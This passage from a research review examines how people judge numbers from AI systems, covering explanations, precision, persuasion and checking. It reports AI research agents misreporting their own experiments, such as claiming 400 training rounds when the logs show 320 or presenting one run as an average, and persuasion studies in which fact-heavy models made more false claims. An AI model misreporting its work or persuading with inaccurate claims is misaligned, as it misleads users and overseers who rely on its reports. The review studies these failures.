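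On the visual puzzles, seeing explanations written by a language model didn't make people more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. People who saw probabilities were the most accurate and the most likely to reach the right answer after the AI had given a wrong one, but no added support did significantly better than the bare answer. On the logic problems, the model's explanations did better than both probabilities and explanations written by experts, and people who saw them were the most likely to recover from the AI's errors.

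In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch argued much more strongly against prose. They described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations increased people's confidence and reliance without reliably improving their accuracy. On the visual puzzles, they reported that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from AI errors, and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy than explanations did.

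The abstract of the current version contains none of these claims. The researchers may still believe them, but anyone who cites the study as evidence that fluent explanations hide errors is relying on a version the researchers have since rewritten. The result for the logic problems appears in both versions and suggests the opposite.

That result also contrasts with an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who used questions from the same admission test and found that explanations helped no more than bare recommendations. Language models now write far better explanations than AI systems did in 2021. A reader can also compare an argument about a logic problem with the problem itself, sentence by sentence, which is harder with a verbal description of shapes. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the form of help to the task and to the evidence available to people.

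### Prose added to figures

Chatbots often give people a table and then a paragraph about it, so a useful experiment would show everyone the same figures and add prose for only some. Marusich and colleagues used this design to test income and course predictions. Accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to.

An experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021) is often cited as evidence that raw data can be better than data with explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the experiment were less accurate with explanations from LIME or SHAP, methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction, than with the raw data alone. The paper cites the experiment among studies of visual explanations, such as charts of these scores, so it is evidence about extra numbers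 and graphics more than about fluent prose. The result resembles that of the apartment price experiments, in which people who saw a model's internal numbers became worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of adding prose to figures when judging a numerical claim, but they used language models as stand-ins for non-expert readers. Each claim was a forecast of how much electricity a household would use in a week. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time with the figures alone and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their stated confidence was also about the same, at 3.81 and 3.92 out of 5. People might respond to the explanations differently from these two models.

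| Study | Forms compared | Was the claim numerical? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 prose and search results | Yes, a ratio of two measurements | On the planted error, 47% chose correctly with prose and 93% with search, but the two groups saw different information |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, second experiment | The same prose with and without coloured numbers | Yes, the same ratio | On the planted error, 26% chose correctly with plain text and 53% to 58% with colours |
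| Palod and colleagues | Bare answer and four kinds of prose | Partly | Wrong answers accepted: 54% bare and 47% to 58% with prose, differences that could be chance |
| Spillner and colleagues | Text, bar chart, highlighting and no explanation | No, graduate or drop out | Text and charts both went with more switching to the AI's prediction, with no clear difference between them |
| *Fool Me Once* | Text, heat map, both and neither | No, diagnoses | When the AI was wrong, people did worse with text alone than with a heat map |
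| Cohen and colleagues | Bare answer, explanation and probability | No, puzzles and logic problems | Explanations didn't help on visual puzzles but did best on logic problems |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Figures with and without prose | Yes, but the judges were AI models | Prose made no detectable difference to accuracy |

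## Whether length, detail and exact figures add to belief

An explanatory paragraph is longer than a bare answer, and it usually contains more facts and often more exact figures. Most experiments that compare the two change all of these at once, so an effect of "prose" could come from any of them. The chatbot in the rent example could pad its paragraph, add the number of new students, or change €1,380 to €1,383.40. Any of these might make the figure more believable without making it more accurate, since the true rent is €1,140.

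### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations. In their second experiment, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. About two thirds got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects such as physics and history, and the rest got trivia.

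The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded, which had a strong effect of its own.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The evidence for the first difference was very strong, with a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25.

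The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score about 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one. This resembles the invented table at the start, although these participants gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting answers.

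The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The researchers got the short explanations by telling the model to use as few words as possible, and a 115-word explanation will usually give more reasons than a 34-word one. To isolate length, they would have had to pad the short explanations without adding information.

The participants also knew too little to make much use of extra detail. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time. People who know a subject well might spot an error in a long explanation that they would miss in a short one. The researchers found no good evidence of this among participants who rated their own knowledge highly, but they didn't test real experts. They also didn't report results for numerical answers separately.

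### More facts

The largest experiments on whether facts persuade are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than the simple instruction did.

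The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion averaged 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is quite uncertain.

When the AI made more claims, a smaller share of them tended to be accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model and method that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the whole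 study. That works out at six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems more likely to be a by-product of asking a model for a great many facts.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders, some of whom were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. Even after the debaters had spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI, it moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers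 limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and slowed its replies to human speed.

This restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, but it also reduced the word count and the speed. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate the effects of claims and words statistically, and found that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Persuasion seems to depend on the total number of facts rather than their density. Based on the averages in the paper, the restricted AI made a claim roughly every 30 words and the unrestricted AI roughly every 50, yet the unrestricted AI persuaded people more.

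The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

We also don't know why more claims would persuade people. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of points as a sign of a strong case, in which case a list of facts would increase belief in a wrong figure as much as in a right one.

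People were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were.

In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. People rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on every quality the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal, so the result doesn't show that the facts caused the larger increase.

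Both sets of experiments measured political attitudes or donations, not belief in a single figure. Someone can come to favor a housing policy after hearing 37 claims without being sure of any of them. A political opinion also has no true value to compare it with, so there is no way to calculate discrimination. The experiments also used conversations, which in the 2025 study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so one paragraph about rents would probably have less effect.

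### Why an exact figure sounds informed

A figure of 37.4% is more exact than "over a third", and listeners may take that as a sign that the speaker has looked it up. The philosopher Paul Grice gave a general account of such inferences. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) summarises his view that people in conversation expect one another to say only what they know to be true, to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, to stay relevant, and to be clear. A speaker who follows these rules would include the ".4" only if they had evidence for it and the listener needed it.

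In a pilot test by Zhang and Schwarz, 45 people considered two reports of a marathon winner's time, "2 h 48 min" and "2 h 48 min 2.92 s". Neither report mentioned the runner-up, but 82% thought the report with the exact time was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind. They apparently reasoned that no one would give hundredths of a second unless the finish was close.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether exactness makes an adviser more attractive. In their first experiment, people judged others to be more confident when they gave more exact answers to geography questions. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" as examples. In the second experiment, 163 people played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw price suggestions from audience members and chose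 who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested amounts like $63 to those who had suggested amounts like $60.

These numerical claims came from people, not AI, and the players were choosing an adviser rather than deciding whether an item really cost $63. A charlatan can also add digits as easily as an expert, and *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, an Association for Psychological Science column about the research, points out that exactness affects how confident someone seems, which is not the same as how much they know.

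According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, people may take exactness as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments in which the impression a speaker made by saying "forty-nine minutes" instead of "around fifty minutes" depended heavily on the setting.

Some people may count an exact figure against the speaker. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see a highly confident forecaster as incompetent, unless the situation seemed to justify the confidence. The paper studied stated confidence, not exact numbers, but reflective people might be suspicious of needlessly exact numbers too. In Danry's experiment, however, reflective people were about as easily swayed as anyone else by an AI's explanations.

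### Exact figures from machines

If exact figures carry more weight because they suggest that a speaker chose them with care, exactness should matter less when the figure comes from a machine. Zhang and Schwarz tested this with 112 Americans, who estimated what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $29.75 or $30. Some read that the price came from a major retailer. Others picked three retailers and watched a computer program supposedly calculate the average price.

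| Source of the price | Estimated cost when the price was $29.75 | Estimated cost when the price was $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $25.05 | $21.80 |
| Computer program | $21.65 | $22.40 |

(These estimates come from subtracting the average differences in the paper from the two prices.)

People stayed much closer to an exact price than to a round one when a retailer named it, but exactness made no detectable difference when a program calculated the price. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people don't expect a program to follow Grice's rules of conversation, so they infer nothing from how exact its figures are.

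Another possible reason is that an average of three prices is rarely a round number, so an exact figure shows no particular care, whether a person or a program calculates it. The experiment would have been a cleaner test if the program had reported a single shop's price. It also averaged fewer than 30 people per group, and none of them were deciding whether the $29.75 was correct.

A second experiment shows that an exact figure also has to be relevant to what people are guessing. Students read that LeBron James, ranked fifth, had shot either 50% or 50.2%, then guessed a lower-ranked basketball player's shooting percentage. Their guesses for the eighth-ranked player averaged 41.0% after the round figure and 47.3% after the exact one. Exactness had no detectable effect on guesses for the player ranked 108th.

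*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) found the opposite of the DVD result for AI recommendations. In its five studies, consumers evaluated AI recommendations more favourably, and were more willing to act on them, when the information contained exact numbers. The analysis suggests that exact numbers had this effect by increasing trust. The effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the recommended product.

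The two findings may be compatible. A program that averages prices only calculates, while an AI that recommends a product gives advice, which is more like what a person does. A chatbot is even more like a person, because it answers in full sentences and adapts its reply to the question. If this explains the difference, people should read more into a chatbot's decimals than into those of Zhang and Schwarz's program. But the 2021 studies came before ChatGPT, and they measured evaluations and intentions, which can differ from what people do, as with the pilots and their engine fire. The language-model experiments above don't settle the question either, because neither Steyvers nor Hackenburg varied how exact the models' figures were.

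### Why exact claims are less likely to be true

An exact claim may be more believable, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Suppose someone knows nothing about a percentage, so that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

| Claim | Values that make it true | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "Between 30 and 40%" | 30 to 40 | 0.10 |
| "37%" | 36.5 to 37.5 | 0.01 |
| "37.4%" | 37.35 to 37.45 | 0.001 |

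A ten-point range is 100 times as likely to be true as a figure with one decimal, such as "37.4%". The range has a 0.10 chance of being right. If it is right, thehundred possible tenths of a point within it each have a 0.01 chance, so the exact figure has a 0.001 chance overall.

This is a case of a general rule. Two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, or, in symbols,

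P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. Their question about floods demonstrated it. In their most famous example, people read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

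In both examples, the added detail makes the story more convincing and less likely to be true. Similarly, each fact added to an AI's paragraph can make it more convincing while making it less likely that the facts are all true. If a paragraph contains ten claims and each has an 81% chance of being accurate, the rate in the 2025 persuasion study, the chance that all ten are accurate is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. (This assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't.) The main figure can still be right when a supporting fact is wrong, and good supporting facts are a reason to believe it. But a reader who becomes more confident in the whole paragraph with every added detail is making the mistake Tversky and Kahneman described.

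It is less clear that people make this mistake with exact figures. In the price game, they preferred advisers who gave exact amounts, but nobody asked them whether "$63" was more likely to be right than "between $60 and $70". They may also read exact figures as approximate. Few people would call 37.4% false if the true value was 37.6%. If anything within five points counts as right, the exact figure has the same 0.10 chance of being right as the range.

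An exact figure can also be an honest guess. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, considers a forecaster who puts the chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan at 12%. He grants that this can sound like a claim of accuracy to the nearest percent, but argues against rounding to show uncertainty, partly because people don't always mean round numbers as approximations.

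### Whether exactness is a fair cue from an AI

A stronger defence of people who trust exact figures is that a speaker's choice to say "37.4%" is itself information, whereas the conjunction rule compares two claims given the same information. Honest and competent people tend to give exact figures when they have them and round ones when they don't. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found some support for this in estimates that people made under uncertainty. Estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and exactness helped predict accuracy even after accounting for how confident people said they were.

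An exact figure is less likely to be right than a range if all else is equal, but it can still deserve more trust when people tend to give exact figures because they know the answer. For example, a listener might ask 100 people for a percentage. Forty have looked it up and give it to one decimal place, and 95% of them are right. The other 60 remember it only roughly and give a ten-point range, and 80% of them are right. It is reasonable for the listener to trust the exact answers more.

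An AI system might have good data on 40 questions out of 100 but answer all of them to one decimal place. If it is right 95% of the time on those 40, it gets 38 right. On the other 60, suppose it gets the ten-point range right but picks a figure within that range at random, so it is right about one time in a hundred. In total, about 39 of its 100 figures are right. A listener who has learned from people to expect such figures to be right 95% of the time will be badly wrong about the AI, even though its figures look the same as theirs.

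A language model can write "37.4%" as easily as "over a third", whether or not the decimal comes from anywhere. In Danry's study, GPT-3's false figure for the distance from London to Beijing was more exact than its honest one, although the researchers had asked it for a false explanation. The 2025 persuasion study gives broader evidence, having found that models that supplied more facts tended to be less accurate. A listener who applies Grice's rules would instead expect detail to come from someone who knows the subject.

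Some exact figures from AI do deserve more trust. If a chatbot has searched the web and copied 37.4% from an official table, the decimal comes from a measurement. Models also have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities that models assigned to their own answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% or 60% of the time. A system that rounded its figures when these probabilities were low would make exactness a more reliable cue, but readers can't tell from a decimal whether a system does this.

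One advantage of an exact figure is that a sceptical reader can more easily prove it wrong. A tenant who reads in a chatbot's answer that rents average €1,383.40 can check the town's rent survey and see that the number isn't there. A vaguer claim, such as "well over a thousand euros", would be true of both the chatbot's figure and the real one.

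## How lay users check numbers from AI and what they miss

An AI system can get a figure wrong in at least four ways. It can invent the figure, attach a real figure to the wrong thing, miscalculate, or give a correct figure with the wrong unit, base or definition. Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot what a two-room flat costs each month, and every line of the answer is wrong:

| Item | Chatbot's monthly figure | What is wrong with it | Check that catches it |
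|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | €1,380 | Attached to the wrong thing: this is the rent survey's average for three-room flats, and two-room flats average €1,140 | Opening the source |
| Heating, 60 m² at €1.50 per m² | €80 | Miscalculated: 60 × €1.50 = €90 | Repeating the sum |
| Electricity | €660 | Wrong unit: this is the cost for a year, or €55 a month | Order of magnitude |
| Internet | €45 | Invented: no source gives this figure | Opening the source |
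| Total | €2,265 | Miscalculated: the four figures come to €2,165 | Adding up |

The tenant can do three of these checks without looking anything up. Electricity for a small flat doesn't cost half as much as the rent, and the multiplication and addition take a few seconds each to check. These checks don't catch the error in the rent, because €1,380 is a believable amount. If the chatbot had done all its arithmetic correctly, the total would be €2,175 and the rent would still be €240 too high.

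Opening the source works only if the tenant reads it carefully. Someone who searches the rent survey for "1,380" will find it but may not notice that the row is for three-room flats. The invented internet price is easier to doubt because a search finds nothing.

Errors of unit, base or definition can also be too small to look odd. If the survey's rents already include heating, the table counts heating twice, but no line looks out of proportion. A rise from 4% to 5% can be described as one percentage point or as 25%, and both can sound reasonable. In the SUV experiment, GPT-3.5's false cargo figure was a correct measurement of the space with the seats up.

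### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked at which errors are common in papers by AI research agents, systems that run experiments and write up the results themselves. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a public test in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators tend to describe failures like these as fabrication.

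The judge's notes suggested that some papers misstated details of their experiments. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge almost never found outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

The agents had left all their files behind, so the researchers could trace a number in a paper back to the experiment that produced it. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result they claimed to describe and 53 did not. Only 6 of those 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were real numbers that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. (The sample contained extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of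 unsupported numbers are real but misplaced.)

One paper credited a new method with a score of 0.9992 that the older method had achieved. Another reported that a technique multiplied the overhead by 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took. Some papers reported the result of a single run as the average of several.

The obvious automatic test is to check whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files. Of the 211 numbers, 208 passed, including 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. The files contain so many numbers that almost any figure will match one. When the researchers deliberately made numbers wrong by changing the last digits, about 88% of the altered numbers also appeared in the files.

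Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, as a careful tenant would read the row heading in the survey. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were properly supported. It also failed to approve 80 other properly supported numbers, so its failure to confirm a number isn't evidence that the number is false. Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 approved far more of the properly supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

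### How often current systems get figures wrong

The same labels give an estimate of how often recent agents report unsupported figures. After weighting, about 23% of the numbers in one part of the sample did not have the right source, and about 31% in the other part.

This isn't quite an error rate, because an agent may have calculated a number correctly without saving it, and a number with the right source can still be wrong if the experiment was bad. Agents also varied widely around the average. The strict checker approved 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The true shares are higher, because the checker misses many good numbers. The 69% figure comes from a part of the sample with no Astra paper, because the checker hadn't finished processing the one the researchers had drawn.

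People misreport numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention statcheck, a tool that recalculates p-values in psychology papers from the other reported statistics. It found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers it checked.

Writing an original research paper is also much harder than looking up a rent, so this evidence is no reason to expect a chatbot to get a quarter of everyday figures wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had trouble finding questions that chatbots would fail. They had planned to reuse questions that models with web search had recently answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves, using topics on which web sources disagree.

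### Professionals paid to find flaws

Most people who read an analysis by an AI have only its account of what it did, whereas the people who labelled numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues could also consult the agents' files. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether marketing and sales professionals could find flaws in such accounts. The participants had degrees and used marketing data at work at least monthly, but had no professional experience in programming or data science.

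The eight tasks used 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for an invented television company. For each task, a language model, Llama 3.1, wrote and ran code, then described its methods and results in prose. Participants saw the description but not the code. The researchers edited the descriptions where necessary to match what the code had done. Every description still had at least one flaw in the approach rather than in the programming.

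Ten people took part in the first survey. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before looking for shortcomings, and the three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

Participants found a wide range of flaws, and nearly three quarters of these involved technical content, so a lack of training didn't stop people from criticising the methods. But they caught none consistently. Many were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some of the flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

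Several of the flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. When the AI looked for the advertising budget and other settings that would maximise sales, it considered only levels the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more than before is an obvious option. Most people also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. In general, they noticed faulty statements more often than omissions, which are harder to find because readers have to think of what should be there.

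According to one description, a model outperformed another because it had a lower mean squared error, about 133,936,095. This is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. Its square root, about 11,573, is a typical error in the same units as the sales. Whether that error is large depends on how much the company sells, but the description gave neither the company's sales nor the other model's error. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method, but a chief marketing officer saw the problem and complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

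The flaw most relevant to numerical claims was about pricing. The task was to find out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000 and presented the result for that price as the best for the whole range. Five of the ten participants noticed the flaw.

Virk and Liu suspected that the paragraph format had made the AI's decisions hard to notice. For a second survey, they had the model write new descriptions and set them out in separate steps. They also prepared versions that listed two alternative methods for each step, in case people accepted the AI's choices because they couldn't think of any others. Eighteen new participants each judged four descriptions of either kind.

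Eight out of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when the explanation had separate steps, compared with four out of nine when it had steps and alternatives. The steps may have made it clear that the AI had tested only one price, and the technical detail in the alternatives may have hidden this again. But the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.14 for the difference between the plain text and the steps, and p = 0.13 for the difference between the two kinds of steps. The first group also consisted of different people who had read different descriptions.

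This was the only flaw that people found substantially more often with separate steps. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu think seeing alternatives may have made people think harder, but they call this early evidence.

Because every description had a flaw, the study can't measure how well participants could tell flawed descriptions from sound ones. Someone who objected to everything would have found more flaws than someone who objected only with good reason. Some participants also criticised sound methods. One manager wanted the AI to use more data for testing a model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

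### Whether payment makes people more careful

Virk and Liu offered everyone the same bonus, so they couldn't tell whether it helped. Shaw and Nave (2026) varied payment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a set of three experiments with 1,372 people, who could choose whether to consult a chatbot.

The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. They could catch the mistake by adding the prices, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used both reasoning and knowledge questions, and their main results don't separate numerical answers from others.

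Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. People consulted it more than half the time. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. If these effects stayed the same size, access would improve average accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than 15 / (25 + 15) = 37.5% of the time.

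The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 80% of wrong AI answers. This figure is compatible with a 15-point fall in accuracy, because some people who worked alone also got the questions wrong.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. This changed people's overall accuracy, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced it. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback may only partly counteract what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

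Payment also had mixed results in the maze and calculator experiments. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, which could have shown people that the chatbot makes mistakes, so it's hard to say how much of any effect came from the money.

### When checking is one click away

Yazan and colleagues studied a situation closer to ordinary searching. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and links to its sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. A button next to the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and people could also use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited, so the study didn't have to rely on participants' memories.

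On each question, 36% to 38% of people opened no other page. Checking seems to have been more a habit than a response to the question, since 82 people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. In the researchers' statistical models, people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

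Those who did check gained little. The number of ordinary web pages a person visited didn't predict whether they answered correctly. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools rather than from using them.

People did worst on the only question with a numerical answer, and that question shows why searching can fail. It asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, the year Estonia created a legal basis for internet access without calling it a basic human right. Sources on the web also disagree about the date.

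For every question, Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's error, so their experiment is a hard test of web search as a way to catch errors. A tenant who checks a rent against an official survey has a better chance of finding the mistake.

People who considered themselves familiar with a topic did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often. Those who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check its answers detectably more often. They may have been better at judging what they read.

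The researchers also showed half the participants the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. This made them more likely to agree with wrong answers (p = 0.03), but the warm style had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy. With four options, a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

These results probably overstate how often people check. Most people who started the survey dropped out after learning they had to install the browser extension, and those who stayed knew the researchers were recording their visits. To remove people who hadn't made an effort, the researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some of those excluded may have been typical users who trusted the answers.

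Even in this group, hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's answers. They accounted for only 1% of visits to ordinary web pages.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* that people seldom looked at the citations in answers to their own questions. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Participants could see a citation's web address just by moving the mouse over its number.

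People looked at citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. About 42% of the people shown citations looked at one at least once. These figures overstate how much people checked, because someone who saw a web address may not have read the page.

Some participants saw random citations, with links taken from other people's questions that had nothing to do with the answer. They still trusted the answers more than people who saw no citations, though less than people who saw relevant ones. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even the relevant citations didn't necessarily show where an answer had come from, because a search engine had found them after ChatGPT wrote the answer.

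Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers less when they had looked at the citations. People may have looked because they already had doubts, or an irrelevant web address may have put them off. The researchers measured trust rather than acceptance and didn't plant errors, so we can't tell how many false answers people believed. Participants could ask about anything, and the ratings don't separate numerical questions from others.

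The two experiments gave people different reasons to check. Yazan's participants had a search button, had to choose an answer, and received a small reward for accuracy. Ding's participants only had to say how much they trusted an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot out of curiosity is more like Ding's participants, while a tenant about to sign a lease has more to lose than either group.

### How data professionals check

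People who work with data have routines that most chatbot users lack. For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 data visualisation practitioners from eight countries about their use of language models. Eight said they look for visible errors, and one compared this to a "sniff test". Five check a few data points, and five compare summary statistics, such as the highest and lowest values, with the original data. Four run the model's code and three go back to the raw data. These are self-reports, and the researchers didn't test how many errors the methods catch.

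The practitioners' main advantage is that they often have the original data, so they can find errors the tenant could only guess at. But their quicker methods miss some errors. One practitioner described code that runs without errors but groups the data incorrectly, producing results that look fine at first glance. Summary statistics can reveal missing rows or a wrong unit, but if a model swaps the average rents of two districts, the column's highest value, lowest value and average all stay the same.

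Spot checks depend on how common errors are. If a share e of the figures is wrong and someone checks k of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^k

| Share of figures that are wrong | Chance that five checks find an error |
|---|---|
| 23% | 73% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

If 23% of a report's figures are wrong, which is the lower estimate for the average agent-written paper, checking five of them would usually turn up an error. If only 5% are wrong, a person would need to check about 45 figures for a 90% chance of finding an error. As AI systems improve, people who check a few figures will therefore more often find no errors, even in reports that still contain some.

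The formula assumes that a person who checks a wrong figure always recognises the error. If they only confirm that the number appears somewhere in the files, they catch about 3 errors in 53, the rate Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. The chance of finding a problem with five checks then falls from 73% to about 6%.

### What planted errors do to the percentages

Many of these results come from tasks in which researchers made sure the AI would be wrong. Virk and Liu's descriptions all contained flaws, the chatbot in Yazan's experiment was wrong half the time, and Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to produce errors. The calculator and SUV experiments also relied on errors researchers planted or expected. Ding and Alfaqeeh instead used whatever the AI systems produced.

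The percentage of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on how many errors a study plants. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the AI gives 500 right and 500 wrong answers, they accept 400 right and 300 wrong, so 43% of the answers they accept are wrong. If it gives 950 right and 50 wrong answers, they accept 760 right and 30 wrong at the same rates, so only about 4% of the answers they accept are wrong.

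Acceptance rates may also change with the number of errors. People who see repeated mistakes can become suspicious, and one of Yazan's participants wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong". People could accept a larger share of the errors from a system that seldom fails. But researchers tend to choose errors that are hard to spot, and people may catch more of the ordinary errors.

Half of the first group in Virk and Liu's study missed the pricing flaw, even though every task came with a warning and participants had a chance of extra pay. Warnings and rewards should make people more careful than usual, so a busy manager who reads the same paragraph with no reason to suspect a mistake would probably be more likely to miss it.

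## Presentations that help readers reject a wrong number

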